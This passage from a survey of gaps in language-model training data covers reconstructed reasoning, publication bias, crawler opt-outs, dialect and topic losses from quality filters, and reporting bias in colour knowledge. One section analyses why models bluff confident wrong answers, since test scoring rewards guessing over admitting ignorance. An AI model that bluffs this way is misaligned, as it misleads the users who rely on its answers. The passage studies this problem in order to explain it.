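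Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, applied the idea to whole documents. They had models from the Qwen3.5 family reconstruct a plan for each of 1.8 million scientific papers from arXiv, a public archive, and some deliberation before each section, leaving the original text unchanged. Models trained on these versions averaged between 53.5 and 54.3 on four writing tests, depending on which Qwen model had written the plans, compared with 52.1 for a model trained on the same papers as plain text. Plans from the smallest Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, led to the best average. On reasoning tests, the models scored about the same as one that had skipped this stage of training. The gain of one or two points in writing is tentative, because other language models graded the writing and the researchers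 trained each version only once.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the original researchers' actual deliberation remains unknown. The Qwen models worked from summaries of the finished paper, so every plan they wrote leads to the published result. Real research plans often lead elsewhere, and researchers change them. Reconstructing plans from summaries can add the reasons for a choice, but it is unlikely to add an experiment that the researchers ran for three months and dropped.

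### Backtracking and checking

Even a proof that includes every step usually runs straight from the assumptions to the conclusion, while someone working on a hard problem goes back and forth. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked at four habits that written solutions tend to leave out: verification (checking a result along the way), backtracking (giving up an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (splitting a problem into parts) and backward chaining (working back from the target).

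Their interest began with a difference between two models trained to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many puzzles and the kinds of attempt that earn a reward become more likely. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after identical training Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

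Before this training began, Qwen's answers contained more of all four habits than Llama's, which hardly ever included checking or backtracking. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time, so Gandhi and colleagues tried teaching Llama the habits first. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, used particular habits, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had.

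Longer answers alone didn't help. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%. The example solutions didn't need to be correct either. Llama did equally well after training on solutions that showed all four habits but got every answer wrong. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded correct answers, so the examples only had to supply a way of searching, and the model could then learn from the rewards which searches succeed.

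Gandhi and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to label 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two corpora of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were infrequent even in these documents. The count depends on the model's judgement of what qualifies, but it fits how people write mathematics. Authors who find a mistake normally correct it, rather than leaving it in and explaining how they found it.

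The researchers then selected two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, one that showed the habits and one that showed almost none of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both as questions, thoughts and answers, at 8.3 million tokens each. The researchers trained Llama on one set or the other, then gave it the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama matched Qwen-2.5-3B after training on the first set but improved only a little after training on the second. Exposure to Qwen's writing can't explain the difference, because Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets.

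When the researchers had Qwen-2.5-32B write the enriched set, they told it to make sure the rewritten thoughts contained the habits, but they left that instruction out for the other set. Some of the backtracking in the enriched set may therefore have come from the instruction rather than the original web pages. The experiment shows that adding the habits to the training text changes what a model can later learn, but not that selecting the right human documents would be enough.

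It also can't explain why Qwen-2.5-3B already had the habits. Qwen's developers have not disclosed its training data, so nobody outside can count the backtracking in it. Qwen may have seen more human text with the working left in, or its developers may have added worked solutions, perhaps generated by other models. The second explanation is plausible because *ToW* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same family, had instruction data mixed into its pretraining. The original contrast between Qwen and Llama is therefore weak evidence about human writing. The experiments on Llama are much better evidence, since the researchers chose what it trained on.

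These results all come from one game and two small models. Developers have also begun to fill the gap deliberately. The long thinking traces in the Olmo 3 training mix contain the kind of working that finished solutions omit. A current model may therefore not lack backtracking, even though raw mathematical web text contains little of it.

### Results that nobody published

Scientists are more likely to publish a study that found an effect than one that found nothing, a tendency called publication bias. This is one of the few omissions that can be checked against a list of what happened. Turner, Matthews and colleagues made that comparison in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), using records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with which companies had to register their trials in advance. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials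 (51%) positive, but 48 of the 51 trials published in journals (94%) appeared positive.

Companies and researchers left 23 trials unpublished, only one of which the FDA had judged positive. They also made 11 published trials look positive when the FDA had not judged them so. If they had withheld the same trials but described the rest as the FDA did, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. So about half of the distortion in the journals comes from missing trials and half from misdescribed ones. Even if a corpus builder recovered every missing trial, the corpus would still contain the misdescribed ones.

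Most of the loss of null results can occur before researchers submit anything to a journal. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments from one US research programme. About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with about 20% of those with null results. Researchers never wrote up about 65% of the studies with null results.

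Laboratories often record their failures in notebooks that outsiders never see. Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016), in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, digitised records of almost 4,000 reactions from their own laboratory's notebooks, including many that had failed. They used these to train a classifier, a small program (not a language model) that predicts from the ingredients and conditions whether a reaction will produce crystals. In reactions with ingredients the laboratory hadn't used before, the conditions recommended by the classifier succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those chosen by experienced chemists.

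This shows that discarded failures can hold useful information, but not how much they added, because the comparison was with chemists, who remember their own failures, rather than with a program trained only on published successes. That program would have trouble learning the task at all, because it would never have seen a reaction that didn't work. A language model that learns chemistry from journals is in a similar position, except that it can also read general advice about what tends to go wrong.

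Missing failures are harder to replace than missing reasoning. A capable model can often work out the steps missing from a finished proof and check them, because the proof depends on them. Anyone can also generate a failed attempt at Countdown and confirm by arithmetic that it failed. But chemists may have tried a synthesis at other temperatures, and those results can't be worked out from the published synthesis alone. A language model could write a convincing account of a reaction failing under conditions where it would have worked.

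### How rarely text admits ignorance

People who don't know something usually stay silent, so written admissions of ignorance should be far rarer than ignorance itself. People have long suspected that this is why language models answer confidently when they shouldn't, but nobody seems to have published a count that would test it. Searching a corpus for "I don't know" wouldn't be enough, because the phrase is common in fictional dialogue and casual chat, where it may express reluctance or indifference. A useful count would start from questions and compare how often people reply that they don't know the answer with how often they actually don't know it.

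In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people read a forum question about who composed the music for an obscure film. Of these, 950 don't know and move on, and four of the other 50 reply with a name. The thread records the four answers but not the 950 people who didn't know, so a model trained on many such threads learns to predict a name after this kind of question.

Adding the missing replies to the training text wouldn't fix the model, however. If all 950 people had replied "I don't know", more than 99% of the replies would be "I don't know". A model that fitted this text perfectly would give that answer more than 99% of the time, even after learning the composer's name. A model needs to admit ignorance based on what it has learned itself, but people's admissions reflect only what those people knew, and no web page records what the model has learned.

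*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains confident errors without assuming that writers leave out their doubts. Part of the explanation concerns pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the corpus to estimate how many don't appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, a model that fits the corpus well should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer, but next-word training does little to encourage that.

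The rest of their argument concerns what happens after pretraining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability $p$ therefore earns $p$ points on average by guessing and none by declining, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer instead costs $t/(1-t)$ points, guessing earns

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t},$$

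which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Developers who choose between models on the usual tests will favour the ones that guess.

Test scoring seems a better explanation than the silence of web users for why finished assistants still bluff. Developers can write as many examples of admitted ignorance as they like for the later stages of training, so a shortage of them on the web would matter little if tests gave credit for admitting ignorance. Both explanations could be true, though. A corpus with few admissions could give a model the habit of always answering, and the scoring could then preserve that habit.

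*ToW* (short for "thoughts of words") comes closest to an experiment on the corpus side. Xu, Shen and their colleagues took about 6,000 web documents and had GPT-4o guess selected words from the preceding text alone. They inserted a short explanation before the word if the guess was right or nearly right, and the label "unpredictable" if it was wrong. In a sentence about Bruce Lee meeting a film director, for instance, nothing before the word "director" reveals whom he met, so the label marks the word as unpredictable for the model. They inserted about 73,000 notes in all.

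Five models trained on the annotated documents did better on two tests of false or invented claims than the same models trained on the plain documents. The average gain ranged from 1.9 points for Falcon-7B to 10.6 for Llama 3 8B. The explanations and the "unpredictable" labels were added together, so either could have produced the gain. GPT-4o's own knowledge may also have contributed. People who checked a sample disagreed with about a quarter of the automatic judgements because these had accepted an explanation that didn't fit the word. Both tests are multiple choice, so a higher score doesn't mean that a model would respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

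## Whose writing is collected and what the filters remove

Crawlers and filters select unevenly from the texts that people publish. This selection determines $s$ (survival and capture) and $f$ (filtering) in the formula for expected mentions.

### Languages and countries

About half of all websites are in English. W3Techs (2026), which surveys how websites are built, found that English was the most common language in June 2026, at 49.7% of sites, followed by Spanish at 6.1% and German at 6.0%. These figures include only sites whose language W3Techs has identified, and they count a one-page site the same as a newspaper site with a million articles.

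Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* uses Common Crawl's published page counts to list neglected languages. In the August 2026 crawl, 122 languages each made up less than 0.1% of the pages, or at most about 2.1 million pages each. The title's figure of 1.7 billion speakers is much less certain, because the table gives speaker numbers for only seven of these languages. The list is also incomplete, because Common Crawl identifies languages with a program called CLD2, and languages that CLD2 doesn't recognise are left out.

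Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) reports work on language identification and on support for underrepresented languages. This work could recover text that the crawler misses or mislabels, but it can't do much for a language that people mainly speak rather than write, or whose speakers switch to English or French when they write for the public.

A page's country of origin is harder to establish than its language. According to Common Crawl, 42% of addresses in the March 2025 crawl had a country ending such as .de or .in, but an address ending in .com could come from anywhere. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used server location instead. It audited C4, a filtered version of the April 2019 crawl, and found that 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 addresses were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines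 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03% (about 27 pages in a sample of that size), though all four have tens of millions of English speakers.

These figures are too low, since a business in Lagos may rent a server in Virginia. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) instead used what site owners write about themselves. They found 10.3 million English-language websites with an "About" page in Common Crawl and used software to identify the topics, occupations and places mentioned there. The software could assign a country to 63% of the sites. India came third, after the United States and the United Kingdom, so counting by server location misses a lot of Indian writing. The imbalance is smaller by this measure but still large, since New Zealand, with about five million people, was in the top ten, while Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines were not.

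### Sites that refuse crawlers

A website can post a file called robots.txt that specifies which pages crawlers may fetch. The file isn't legally binding, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follows it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced these files back to 2016 for about 14,000 sites that supplied text to the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma.

Restrictions rose sharply after OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, in the summer of 2023. The share of tokens in the three corpora that came from sites completely barring an AI crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the roughly 3,950 sites that contributed the most text, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33%, and among news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%. Longpre and colleagues expect crawls that respect these restrictions to contain less news, social media and forum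 text, and relatively more text from organisations and shops.

The 45% overstates what a typical open corpus would lose. Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted if it barred at least one of several crawlers run by AI developers and archives. Developers who rely on Common Crawl lose only the sites that bar its crawler, CCBot. Among the largest sites in C4, sites that barred CCBot held 13.3% of the tokens, while sites that barred OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9%. Many sites also forbid crawling in their terms of service. Those terms would cover 45% of C4, but most crawlers ignore them.

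A later count suggests that the most popular sites are still the most likely to bar crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 9.5% of the million most popular websites barred CCBot and 10.6% barred GPTBot. Among the thousand most popular, 25.2% barred GPTBot. These are shares of sites and the 2024 figures are shares of tokens, so comparing them can't show a trend.

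A new restriction doesn't remove text that Common Crawl has already archived. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a collection of captioned images from Common Crawl and found rules for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, in 353,000 robots.txt files. The owners probably added the rules after Common Crawl had copied their pages. If a newspaper began blocking CCBot between 2019 and 2025, anyone who combines old and new crawls will have its articles from 2019 but not those from 2025, which adds to the surplus of old text.

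The robots.txt format is also too crude for what site owners want. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that it can't distinguish training from search indexing, and that publishers who try to block commercial AI crawlers often block archives and researchers as well. Some crawlers get around robots.txt restrictions. In August 2025, the internet company Cloudflare documented that Perplexity, an AI search company, was fetching pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler.

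### From a crawled page to a training document

*GneissWeb* (2025) lists the main steps that turned Common Crawl's pages into FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens:

1. A program extracts the text from the page's code.
2. Filters drop adult sites by their address, pages with a score below 0.65 for being English, and pages that break a set of rules about length, symbols and repetition.
3. Another program removes near-duplicates within each monthly crawl.
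4. Most of the rules that produced C4 are applied, such as a minimum number of sentences.

FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus made from FineWeb, adds a classifier that looks for educational text. It keeps 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

### English pages that don't look English

A language identifier estimates how likely a page is to be in a given language, mostly from its words and letter sequences. Builders then set a cutoff, such as 0.5 for the first LLaMA model and 0.99 for C4. To see what such cutoffs remove, Lucy and colleagues took one page from each website in their study and scored it with ten filters, including four English identifiers.

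All four filters tended to give low scores to pages from Asia. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Part of the difference comes from topic, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group of equipment sellers that scored poorly everywhere. But Asian pages still scored lowest when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length.

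They found two other causes. Language identifiers sometimes mislabel English text as another language when it is full of local names and products. Other pages do contain two languages, such as a hotel page that gives each paragraph in English and then in Japanese. A filter that scores the whole page can discard the English half along with the rest.

### Word blocklists

C4's builders dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list had been compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs.

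Such a rule is hard on long pages. If each word has a small probability $q$ of being on the list, a page of $n$ words survives with probability

$$(1 - q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 1 in 5,000, a page of 200 words passes the blocklist 96% of the time and a page of 2,000 words 67% of the time. C4's sizes with and without the blocklist are consistent with longer pages being removed more often. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430. Sexual stories may also be long, which could explain part of the difference.

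Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into clusters by vocabulary. Only 31% of the documents were in clusters that were mainly sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than mentions of the other identities they searched for. They read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or not sexual. Most of the sampled documents were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

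They then looked at dialect, using a program trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to link vocabulary to neighbourhoods. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents the program classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English.

The 42% loss explains only part of the shortage of African American English in C4. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same program to count documents in African American English in both versions of the corpus. They made up 0.11% of the corpus before the blocklist and 0.07% after it. Most of the shortage must therefore arise earlier, from what people post publicly, what the crawler collects and what the other filters accept.

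### Rules about form

Another set of filters checks a page's form without regard to its subject. The best-known rules come from Gopher, a language model built by DeepMind. Lucy and colleagues tested 19 of them. Some set limits on a page's length, on its share of symbols and on how much it repeats itself, and one requires common words such as "the", "of" and "with". Although the rules never mention a topic or a place, they removed very different shares of the pages:

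| | Removed least | Removed most |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the site | Law (19%) | Women's fashion (47%) |
| Owner's occupation or role | Counsellor (16%) | Jewellery designer (42%) |
| Region | Northern Europe (26%) | Eastern Asia (31%) |

The gap between topics is far wider than the gap between regions. A lawyer's website explains things in paragraphs, while a dress shop's website shows photographs with names, sizes and prices. The shop's pages have few complete sentences and a lot of repetition, so they fail the rules however good the shop is. Lucy and colleagues found mostly product names and specifications in the removed pages they looked at. These pages probably made sense with their pictures, but the crawl kept only the text.

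The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of the pages from organisations and 25.9% of those from individuals. Nearly all the other filters also favoured individuals when the researchers compared sites on the same topic. The researchers had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can pay editors, but pages from organisations tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

A model probably loses little when a filter removes a list of shoe sizes. The loss matters more if the filter also removes the few pages on which a jeweller explains how to set a stone. *AboutMe* can't show how often that happens, because it reports removal rates for sites, not the contents of each removed page. It also tests each filter separately, while model builders apply several in a row.

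### Why classifiers act as topic filters

Builders can use rules to detect badly formed pages, but not dull or wrong ones. For that, they train a quality classifier to distinguish text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, from a random sample of the crawl. They then score every crawled page with the classifier and keep those with the highest scores.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, whose analysis applies to any classifier of this type, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) give the score that an ideal classifier would assign to a page $x$:

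$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{crawl}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{crawl}}(x)$ are the probabilities of finding such a page in the reference set and in the crawl. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. That ratio splits into a part for the page's topic and a part for how it is written, given the topic:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{crawl}}(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{topic})}{p_{\text{crawl}}(\text{topic})} \times \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid \text{topic})}{p_{\text{crawl}}(x \mid \text{topic})}.$$

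Suppose science makes up 8% of the reference set and 1% of the crawl, while shopping makes up 2% of the reference set and 10% of the crawl (invented figures). The ratio from topic alone is then 8 for science and 0.2 for shopping. Suppose also that good writing doubles the ratio and bad writing halves it. A badly written science page gets a ratio of 4 and a score of 0.80, while a well-written shopping page gets a ratio of 0.4 and a score of 0.29. The science page scores higher because topic separates the two sets better than style does, even though no one designed the classifier to favor science.

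Lucy and colleagues tested four classifiers that differed only in their reference text. Each kept the top-scoring 10% of pages, so a classifier unaffected by topic would have kept about 10% of every group. One trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to kept 32% of the pages from news and media sites and 43% of those by game developers. One trained on Wikipedia kept 33% of the pages by sopranos and 32% of those by conductors. Both removed pages by home inspectors at some of the highest rates. In a regression, topic affected scores more than region or type of owner (person or organisation) did for most of the classifiers.

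The classifiers also gave slightly lower scores to people in less prestigious occupations. The relationship was weak, but it fits the earlier finding about school newspapers in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*

Nait Saada and colleagues found that the surviving pages often don't resemble the reference set. They trained small models on smaller and smaller top-scoring portions of a crawl, then measured how well each model predicted the reference text. With several reference sets, the predictions improved at first and then got worse as the filtering became more selective. For two of the sets, the most selective filtering gave worse predictions than no filtering at all. This happens because the formula gives a high ratio to pages that are rare in the crawl as well as to pages that are common in the reference set.

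Classifiers can also pick up accidental features. The classifier that used OpenOrca, a set of questions and model-written answers, as its reference learned to prefer short documents because OpenOrca's were shorter than the crawled ones. The preference disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues matched the lengths of the crawled examples.

### The classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

Most of the filters in *AboutMe* date from 2020 to 2023. More recently, the classifiers behind two widely used corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, have taken their standards for good human writing partly from language models. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B rated sample pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to reproduce its ratings. For DCLM, the reference set combines answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with OpenHermes, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers.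 *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which used GPT-4o mini to label individual lines as good or bad, warns that such labels reflect the judging model's own training data.

Deas and colleagues included both classifiers in an audit of 16 filters, and measured how much African American English various corpora contain. These are the shares of documents that their program put in that category:

| Corpus | Share of documents |
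|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The dialect's share of FineWeb-Edu is about one-thirtieth of its share of FineWeb, the corpus FineWeb-Edu was selected from. FineWeb-Edu's makers wanted educational text, so some drop was to be expected, but this drop is so large that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu alone would get almost no examples of the dialect.

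Deas and colleagues audited 16 filters by comparing their average scores for African American English and White-aligned English documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters scored the African American English documents lower on average.

This result is weaker than it looks because the program that chose the documents is unreliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check documents from C4. Among those the program had classified with at least 80% confidence, the speakers found features of African American English in fewer than a third. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of rappers, which a quality filter should mark down. If the RedPajama-v2 sample contains as many of these lists, the 13 filters may have marked documents down partly because they were spam. The program's unreliability also affects the shares in the table and the 42%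 loss from the blocklist.

Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on transcripts of real conversations in African American English. Eleven of the 16 filters scored these transcripts higher than song lyrics and tweets in the dialect. There were no matching transcripts from white speakers, so this result is weak evidence about bias. A better test would give the filters the same conversation in both dialects. Transcripts of conversations in African American English are rare on the web, so even a fair filter would have few to keep.

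The text that remains in the corpora can also misrepresent the dialect. The native speakers thought 51% of the C4 documents that had its features were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

### When higher scores cost coverage

Builders filter because it raises test scores. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on equal amounts of text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as they kept a smaller top-scoring share of the crawl. In another experiment, they used a classifier to select a large "high-quality" corpus, then filtered the crawl again with that corpus as the reference. A model trained on the second selection got 53.8% of the questions right, and one trained on the first got 50.1%. Filtering can also save computation.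 In *FinerWeb-10BT*, GPT-2 did as well or slightly better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, when it trained on less text with the bad lines removed.

Some of the measured gain may come from test questions that leaked into the training text. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an experiment that hid test questions in a large web corpus and used four classifiers to rank everything. The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. Copies of these tests circulate on the web. If builders use this classifier to keep the top tenth of a crawl, they keep all the leaked questions, which become ten times as frequent in the remaining text. A model can then score higher because its training data included the answers. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the usual gain this accounts for.

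Even without leaks, the choice of filter affects which tests a model does well on. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. FineWeb-Edu gave better results on MMLU and other exam-style tests, while DCLM gave better results on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which concern everyday knowledge. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better of the two on nearly every test. People tend not to write down everyday knowledge, so a filter that selects for lessons and explanations may leave even less of it in the training data. But both corpora are heavily filtered, so the comparison can't show whether training on either one gives worse results on everyday knowledge than training on unfiltered text.

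Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test for whether filtering involves a trade-off. One model trains on cleaner text and another on dirtier text, and both then predict the *dirtier* text. If the model trained on cleaner text does better, there is no reason to train on the dirtier text, even for someone who cares about that sort of text. When they made text dirtier by scrambling the words in some documents, the model trained on cleaner text usually did better. The main exception was a model trained without any scrambled documents.

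When they ranked documents with a quality classifier instead, models trained on high-scoring pages were no longer generally better at predicting low-scoring ones. Much of what the classifier rejects therefore seems to be a different kind of text rather than a damaged version of the same kind. Removing it helps a model that will mostly answer exam questions, but can hurt one whose users write in a dialect or want help writing product descriptions for their shop.

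Filters also remove mentions of named entities, such as people and places. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), word lists removed at most 4.2% of these mentions, while filters based on similarity to a reference set removed between 11.2% and 44.6%. The similarity-based filters also left most of the toxic text in place, so protecting users from abuse is not a reason to choose them.

For languages with less text, strict filtering can leave too little to train on. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports training runs of 103 billion tokens on filtered web text in several languages. In most runs, the model saw each token at most twice. But when the researchers kept only the top 10% of the Arabic text, they had to copy it ten times. Repeating the remaining pages does not recover a rare fact that appeared only on a rejected page.

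Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using classifiers to remove the worst text rather than to select a small "golden" set. FineWeb-Edu also has a version with a lower threshold, which keeps 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. Comparing the topics, dialects and regions in the two versions would show how much coverage the stricter threshold removes.

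## Whether larger models and more data correct what was left unsaid

Language models have improved largely by getting larger and training on more text. But more text from the same kinds of writers has the same gaps, so it isn't obvious that scale should help with what people leave unsaid. Statisticians see a similar problem in surveys that are huge but not random.

### What a large but selective sample is worth

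Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, works out exactly how far such a sample can mislead. For each member of a population, let $G$ be the quantity of interest, and let $R$ be 1 if someone recorded that member and 0 if nobody did. The average over the recorded members is $E(RG)/E(R)$, where $E$ means the average over the whole population. Subtracting the true average, $E(G)$, leaves $\text{Cov}(R,G)/E(R)$. If $f$ is the share of the population that someone recorded, then $E(R) = f$ and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

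$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being recorded and the value of $G$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $G$. This is pure algebra and holds for any dataset, as long as the recorded values are correct.

Suppose half of a country's voters support a candidate, 1% of all voters answer a survey, and $\rho$ is 0.005. The error is $0.005 \times 9.95 \times 0.5$, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of $n$ people is typically off by $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which comes to 2.5 points when $n$ is about 400. In general, the selective sample is worth about

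$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

random cases. The size of the population doesn't appear in this formula. One per cent of the voters is worth about 400 random ones whether 20,000 people answered or 20 million.

A small difference in response rates can produce a correlation of 0.005. In this example, 1.05% of the candidate's supporters answered, compared with 0.95% of everyone else. Meng estimates a correlation of about this size from a survey on the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. If 1% of eligible American voters answered, that would be 2.3 million people, and the usual margin of error would be about 0.06 percentage points, about 40 times smaller than the actual error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

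Even slightly biased selection can make a big sample far less informative than its size suggests. If the correlation between being in the sample and a person's answer is 0.05, half of all American voters, or 115 million people, are worth at most 400 random ones. A post on a statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), traces the mistake of trusting big samples to a reasonable intuition. A sample of 99% of the population gives almost the right answer even if the selection was somewhat biased, so it seems that any big sample should come close too.

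Selection can be far stronger in written text than in a survey. In the earlier coin example, onlookers recorded every tail and half of the heads, 70 tosses out of 100. The correlation between landing heads and being recorded is about −0.53, so the 70 records estimate the share of heads about as accurately as eight random tosses would. If the onlookers had watched a million tosses, their 700,000 records would still be about as accurate as eight random tosses.

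More writing from the same people doesn't help either. Suppose the survey reaches twice as many voters, so that 2.1% of the candidate's supporters and 1.9% of other voters answer. The share of voters recorded doubles, but the correlation between supporting the candidate and answering also rises, from 0.005 to 0.007, so the error is still 2.5 points. More data reduce the error only if they come from people or situations that the earlier data missed.

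All of this applies to averaging the recorded cases, as someone does when they count "green banana" and "yellow banana" to find out what colour bananas are. Meng leaves predictions about individual cases to a separate paper, and he stresses that the same dataset can be excellent for one question and useless for another. A language model can draw on sentences that the count ignores, such as a recipe that calls for waiting until the bananas turn yellow, or a picture book that goes through the colours of fruit. It can also learn that a sentence beginning "Most bananas are" tends to continue differently from one about a particular banana. So the formula doesn't rule out that a model could recover the typical colour from biased text, if the text contains the evidence.

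### Colours and events in text-only models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the comparisons of Gordon and Van Durme on models such as BERT and RoBERTa and found that the models partly corrected the bias. For frequent but seldom mentioned actions, outcomes and properties, the models gave better estimates of plausibility than those drawn from the text. But they overestimated very rare ones, exaggerating a bias already in the corpus. For colours, Shwartz and Choi took their correct answers from word pairs in Wikipedia, which have a reporting bias of their own.

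*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by asking crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. (The title refers to a thought experiment about an octopus that learns human language without ever seeing what the words refer to.) The researchers rejected any batch of answers in which spinach wasn't mostly green. They sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (such as carrots), 208 with a few (such as apples) and 115 that can be almost any colour (such as cars).

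In Google's collection of digitised books, a colour word came directly before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions for the single-coloured objects, 9.7% for those with a few colours and 20.3% for the rest. These percentages measure almost directly $d$, the chance that a writer who mentions a thing includes a particular detail, and $d$ falls as the detail becomes easier to guess. For example, "green banana" occurs more than four times as often as "yellow banana".

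Paik and colleagues tested 14 text-only models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families with sentences like "Most bananas are ___". The models' colour rankings correlated at about 63 with colour counts from books but only at 40 to 43 with people's judgments, where 100 is perfect agreement. For objects with one typical colour, the best model named it 43% of the time, while picking the colour with the highest count was right 44% of the time. The researchers concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone.

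That conclusion lasted about a year. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same objects to much larger models, using the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color". These are the percentages of single-coloured objects for which each model ranked the right colour first, either with the prompt alone or with five worked examples before it:

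| Source of the answer | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from books | – | 43.9 | – |
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 30.8 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 39.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4 | 73.2 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0 | 80.8 |

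The GPT-3 model sizes are outside estimates, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed them. The remaining mistakes were mostly debatable. Of ten errors by the largest PaLM model, only one (red picnic baskets) was clearly wrong.

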